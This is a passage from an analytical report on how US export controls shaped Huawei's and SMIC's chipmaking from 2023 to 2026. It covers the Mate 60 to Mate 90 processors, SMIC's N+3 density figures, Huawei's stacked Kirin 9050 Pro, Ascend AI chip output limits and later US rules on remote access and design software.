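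A later effort concentrated on fewer companies. CSIS describes reports from March 2023 of a closer partnership between the government, Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura. New tools have to be proven in a working plant, and SMIC had little reason to risk its output on Chinese machines while it could buy better ones abroad. It had more reason to try them with Huawei as a customer and the government sharing the risk. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of this Huawei directs, because it often works through companies with other names.

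The analyst in The Wire China called Huawei the head of a "public-private team" and thought it would not have launched such a phone without full government backing. Some observers saw a political purpose in the timing. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) quotes the China commentator Bill Bishop, who called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo". It also suggests that the companies may have wanted more support from the Big Fund. Both are guesses about motive, and the funding motive would apply to almost any Chinese chipmaker with good news.

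Fuller, who had passed on the rumour of a yield below 10 per cent, argued in The China Project that the state was in effect paying for inefficient production. A yield that low would mean somebody was covering a large loss, but his argument depends on the rumour being true. If yields were as high as SemiAnalysis believed, Huawei could have paid for the chips out of the price of the phone. The question can't be settled from SMIC's published accounts, because state help may reach a chipmaker as cheap capital or through a customer willing to overpay.

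Even if Fuller was right, waste alone would not have stopped production while Beijing was willing to pay for it. In his brief, Chorzempa cited a US government estimate that YMTC had received $24 billion in subsidies, and he thought such sums threatened Samsung and SK Hynix. Yet YMTC's output was expected to shrink once it lost access to American tools. His example suggests that money could cover the losses of a plant that was already equipped, but could not quickly replace missing machines.

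Much more of the phone was designed and made in China than in earlier Huawei models. The Mate 40 of 2020 had radio parts from the American firm Qorvo and Murata of Japan, and the Mate 50 had a 4G chip from Qualcomm, according to The China Project's *Huawei’s made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023). Hogan cites TechInsights' finding that Chinese plants made between half and two thirds of the silicon in the new phones, up from a third before. Huawei also designed or adapted four of the processor's eight main computing cores, along with its graphics and AI units, where it had once relied on designs from the British firm Arm.

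Some of the remaining foreign parts, including the SK Hynix memory, were hard to replace. The China Project says that Huawei had stockpiled the memory before the 2020 sanctions, though SK Hynix was still investigating how its chips had got into the phone when Hogan wrote in December. Because a stockpile runs out, relying on one is evidence of good planning more than of independence from foreign suppliers.

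Counting parts also leaves out the American and Dutch machines SMIC used to make the processor. Chorzempa's forecast depended partly on whether China could build such equipment itself. The phone showed that Chinese firms could do more with foreign tools than Washington had expected, but by that standard it did not show that China was self-reliant.

The controls probably did strengthen the drive to replace those tools. Hogan, who thought the controls were working, also wrote that they were "merely supercharging" China's plan for self-reliance, and that each extension of the controls to older technology would matter less because more countries could supply it. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, described a report that concluded Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Chorzempa had stressed this long-run drawback,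 but the controls were not its only cause, since Beijing had set up the Big Fund five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The controls added a commercial motive, because Chinese chipmakers that had preferred the best foreign machines now had to consider whether they could still get parts for them.

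## Huawei's and SMIC's chips from 2024 to 2026

Huawei followed the Mate 60 Pro with the Pura 70 in April 2024 and the Mate 70 that November. In a teardown for SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report that SMIC made the phones' processors, the Kirin 9010 and Kirin 9020, on its N+2 process. Both processors were new designs, so they can't have come from a stockpile of old TSMC chips, as Jefferies had suspected of the chips in some Mate 60 phones. SMIC could evidently keep the process running for years after its American engineers had left, though the two phones don't show how much that cost.

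They also showed that SMIC was not advancing beyond 7 nm. Some forecasts had predicted a 5 nm chip for the Mate 70, and early reports described a 2025 Huawei laptop processor as 5 nm, but both turned out to be 7 nm. SMIC therefore made Huawei's best processors on its N+2 process for about two years. TSMC had taken about as long, from 2018 to 2020, to move from 7 nm phone chips to 5 nm ones.

### A third version of the 7 nm process

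Huawei released the Mate 80 series in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 chip in the Mate 80 Pro Max with N+3, a denser successor to its N+2 process and the most advanced process in China. TechInsights found that N+3 was still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV. They measured N6 on a MediaTek chip for cheap phones. In the table, a standard cell is the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build a chip's logic. Two of the N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage reductions that Ahmad and Wagner give.

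| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest wiring | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

Gate spacing and cell height both shrank by 9.5 per cent from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3, so a cell of the same design takes up about 18 per cent less area. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC's N6 fits 108 million. SMIC had thus matched the density of N6, which uses EUV, without any EUV machines of its own.

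With DUV, one round of line-doubling gets the spacing of the finest wiring down to about 40 nm, which is enough for TSMC's N6. SMIC had to double the lines twice to reach 32.5 nm, which adds masks and makes the layers harder to align. SMIC also saved space by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side. TSMC did not do this on N6.

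The 32.5 nm wiring in SMIC's N+3 process is tighter than the 36 nm wiring in Intel's newest laptop processors. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison true but cherry-picked. These wires only connect parts within a single cell, and Intel can space its own more loosely because it supplies power from the back of the chip. Overall, N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than the densest version of Intel's process.

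N+3 counts against Digits to Dollars' 2023 view that Chinese manufacturers had reached their technical limit. Burn Lin's prediction that SMIC would reach 5 nm with its existing machines has not come true yet, but it looks less far-fetched. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible next process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm. They think each change it needs is plausible by itself. Together, the changes would extend quadruple patterning to more layers, and the step would probably take longer and cost more than the one from N+2 to N+3.

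The yield of N+3 is as uncertain as that of N+2 was. Tom's Hardware quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring. His expectation is reasonable, but he inferred it from the chip's dimensions, not from a count of working chips. The same article attributes the progress to equipment SMIC bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools. If so, the October 2022 controls came too late to stop SMIC from getting the machines it used for a further generation of chips.

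### What the phones gained

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, almost the same as its predecessor. Huawei used the extra density to add a processor core, two more graphics units and larger caches (memory on the chip). The chip ran graphics tests 70 to 79 per cent faster. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Pro version performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier.

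Huawei is much further behind on efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on whole-number calculations than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt against 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. SMIC's process explains only part of this gap, because Huawei's core designs are also behind. Huawei's fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as one that Arm designed in 2021. Comparing finished phones therefore makes SMIC look further behind than it is.

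The memory in these phones is mixed evidence on self-reliance, because Huawei now has a Chinese supplier for a part it once had to import but was still getting recent foreign memory. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from the Chinese maker CXMT in some of the 16-gigabyte Pro Max phones and from Samsung in others. The 12-gigabyte Pro had a type of Samsung memory that has been in volume production only since 2022, so Huawei can't have stockpiled it before the 2020 sanctions, as it reportedly did with the memory in the Mate 60 Pro.

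### Huawei's stacked chips

On 25 May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented a new approach to chip design, which Bloomberg Law's *Why Huawei’s Chipmaking Plan Has Investors Buzzing* (2026) says captivated investors. Huawei calls the approach the tau scaling law, after the Greek letter engineers use for a time delay. Designers try to cut the time signals spend travelling, rather than relying on smaller transistors. The main technique, LogicFolding, splits each part of a processor between two pieces of silicon and bonds them face to face. Signals then travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across, which saves power and allows higher speeds.

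Huawei aims to match the density of the 1.4 nm generation by 2031. The comparison favours Huawei because it counts the transistors in every layer of the stack but the area of only one layer. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to the MI450X, an AI chip from the American company AMD, and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with Huawei's own figure of 295 million for 2031.

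TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* argues that HiSilicon had "simply rebranded advanced packaging". It points out that engineers have had such ideas for five decades, but that cost and heat kept the ideas from catching on.

Huawei brought such a chip to market within months. The Mate 90 series launched on 1 October 2026, and its most expensive standard model, the Pro Max, has a stacked processor called the Kirin 9050 Pro. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper piece holds most of the computing circuits and the lower one holds the caches and external connections. About 80,000 vertical links carry power and signals through the lower piece, and the clearance around them takes up about 8 per cent of its usable area.

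Geekerwan identified the upper piece as N+3 and the lower as N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. If that is right, SMIC's process had not advanced since the Mate 80, and the improvement came from design and assembly. Stacking requires two pieces of advanced silicon for every phone, and a fault in either can ruin the pair unless the manufacturer finds it before bonding them. If 80 per cent of each kind worked and the manufacturer didn't test them before bonding, only 64 per cent of the pairs would work.

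Huawei kept the stacked chip for its most expensive phones, perhaps because of cost or short supply. The cheapest Mate 90 uses a Kirin 9030, and the Kirin 9030 that Ahmad and Wagner took apart was a conventional chip with no stacked logic. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, an article in the state-run Global Times, nevertheless describes every model as having a chip based on the tau law. The Pro Max costs 9,499 yuan, against 5,999 for the cheapest phones in the range. Shortly before the launch, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, admitted that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

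Amir (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, that Huawei also described its new phone chip as free of American components. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a chip with no American parts can still be made on American machines.

### AI chips and the problem of scale

AI chips are harder for SMIC to supply than phone chips, because they are much larger and data centres need them in great numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) adds that he expected most of them to stay in China. Kessler had a reason to stress the low number, because he was answering lawmakers who feared that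 China was gaining ground, but he also warned them against "a false sense of security".

Yield alone doesn't easily explain such a low figure. At the yield that Gregory Allen's source gave for the Ascend 910B, each wafer provides about 16 working processors. Even if every Ascend contained two such processors, 200,000 Ascends would take 25,000 wafers, which is less than one month's production at the capacity SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to reach by mid-2024. SMIC may have had far fewer wafers to spare for Ascends than that capacity suggests, perhaps because phones took so many. Some other part, such as the fast memory that AI chips need, may have been scarce, or Kessler's estimate may have been too low.

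TSMC made the processors in the Ascend 910C whose teardown Epoch AI described, although US rules had barred it since 2020 from making Huawei's designs. Those chips are evidence of a gap in enforcement, not of what SMIC can do with DUV machines. Kessler's figure was for Huawei's total, so SMIC's own contribution may have been even smaller.

The Chinese government has been trying to widen production beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, which had made only older chips, at the government's direction "rather than by choice". They name the AI chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head as possible beneficiaries. A second manufacturer would make it harder to hold China back by restricting one company, although the licence does not include the machines needed to make the chips.

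A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. MERICS's *Semiconductors* puts China's investment through the Big Fund since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion), not counting money from local governments and private investors. It describes Huawei as the central force in the state's effort to develop its own chips.

### The controls in 2025 and 2026

The United States has meanwhile put much of its effort into restricting sales of finished AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule, due to take effect on 19 November, also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high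 risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this licence requirement. Horsley's *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop China from reaching the most powerful American chips through third countries.

Part of the rule concerns the TSMC problem. When a contract manufacturer exports an advanced logic chip, the US rules presume it is restricted unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The bureau has now reduced the number of ways to rebut that presumption for designers in restricted countries. Manufacturers must also check who owns or controls their customers. These provisions don't cover chipmaking machines, which mattered most for the Mate 60 Pro.

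Washington has been less steady in its policy on chip design software. It restricted software for the most advanced chips in 2022 and greatly widened the restrictions in 2025. Less than two months later it lifted the added restrictions as part of a trade deal over rare earths, metals for which many industries depend on China. Huawei gained nothing from the reversal because it was still on the Entity List, but by then it had been designing processors with Chinese software for years. Ahmad and Wagner think the restrictions forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to develop such software, though it does not yet replace the full American range.

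The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank in Washington, argued in 2025 that the controls had strengthened Huawei. The controls have made Huawei more independent, as it now has Chinese design software, some Chinese memory and a Chinese manufacturer, all of which it would have needed less if TSMC had still been making its chips. But its products are worse than they would have been without the controls. Huawei was among the first companies to sell a phone with a 5 nm chip in 2020, but in 2026 it was selling phones with chips from a less advanced process.

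People who think the controls work point to China's shortage of computing power. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a campaign group, wrote that large Chinese technology companies had spoken of struggling to get chips. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told Congress that the controls were "not a panacea" but "have bought us some time". The November rule rests on a similar premise, since Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips abroad if Huawei could supply enough good ones at home. A shortage shows that the controls are working now but not how long they will keep working, and Chan also described a Chinese race to replace everything from design software to lithography machines.

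It isn't clear whether Chorzempa changed his mind over these years, but the later chips help test his 2023 forecast that Chinese chipmaking would fall further behind. SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in getting a 7 nm chip into a phone. By December 2026, it was more than six years behind at 5 nm and still hadn't reached it. That supports his forecast, though the gap has grown slowly and SMIC's N+3 process is part of the way from 7 nm to 5 nm.

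Chorzempa and von Daniels's warning about companies "designing out" American technology has held up at least as well. Huawei's move to Chinese design software is a clear example. As they feared, a ban on American software now gives Washington less leverage over Huawei than it did in 2020. The two predictions are compatible, because a country can fall further behind the leading manufacturers while coming to depend less on them.
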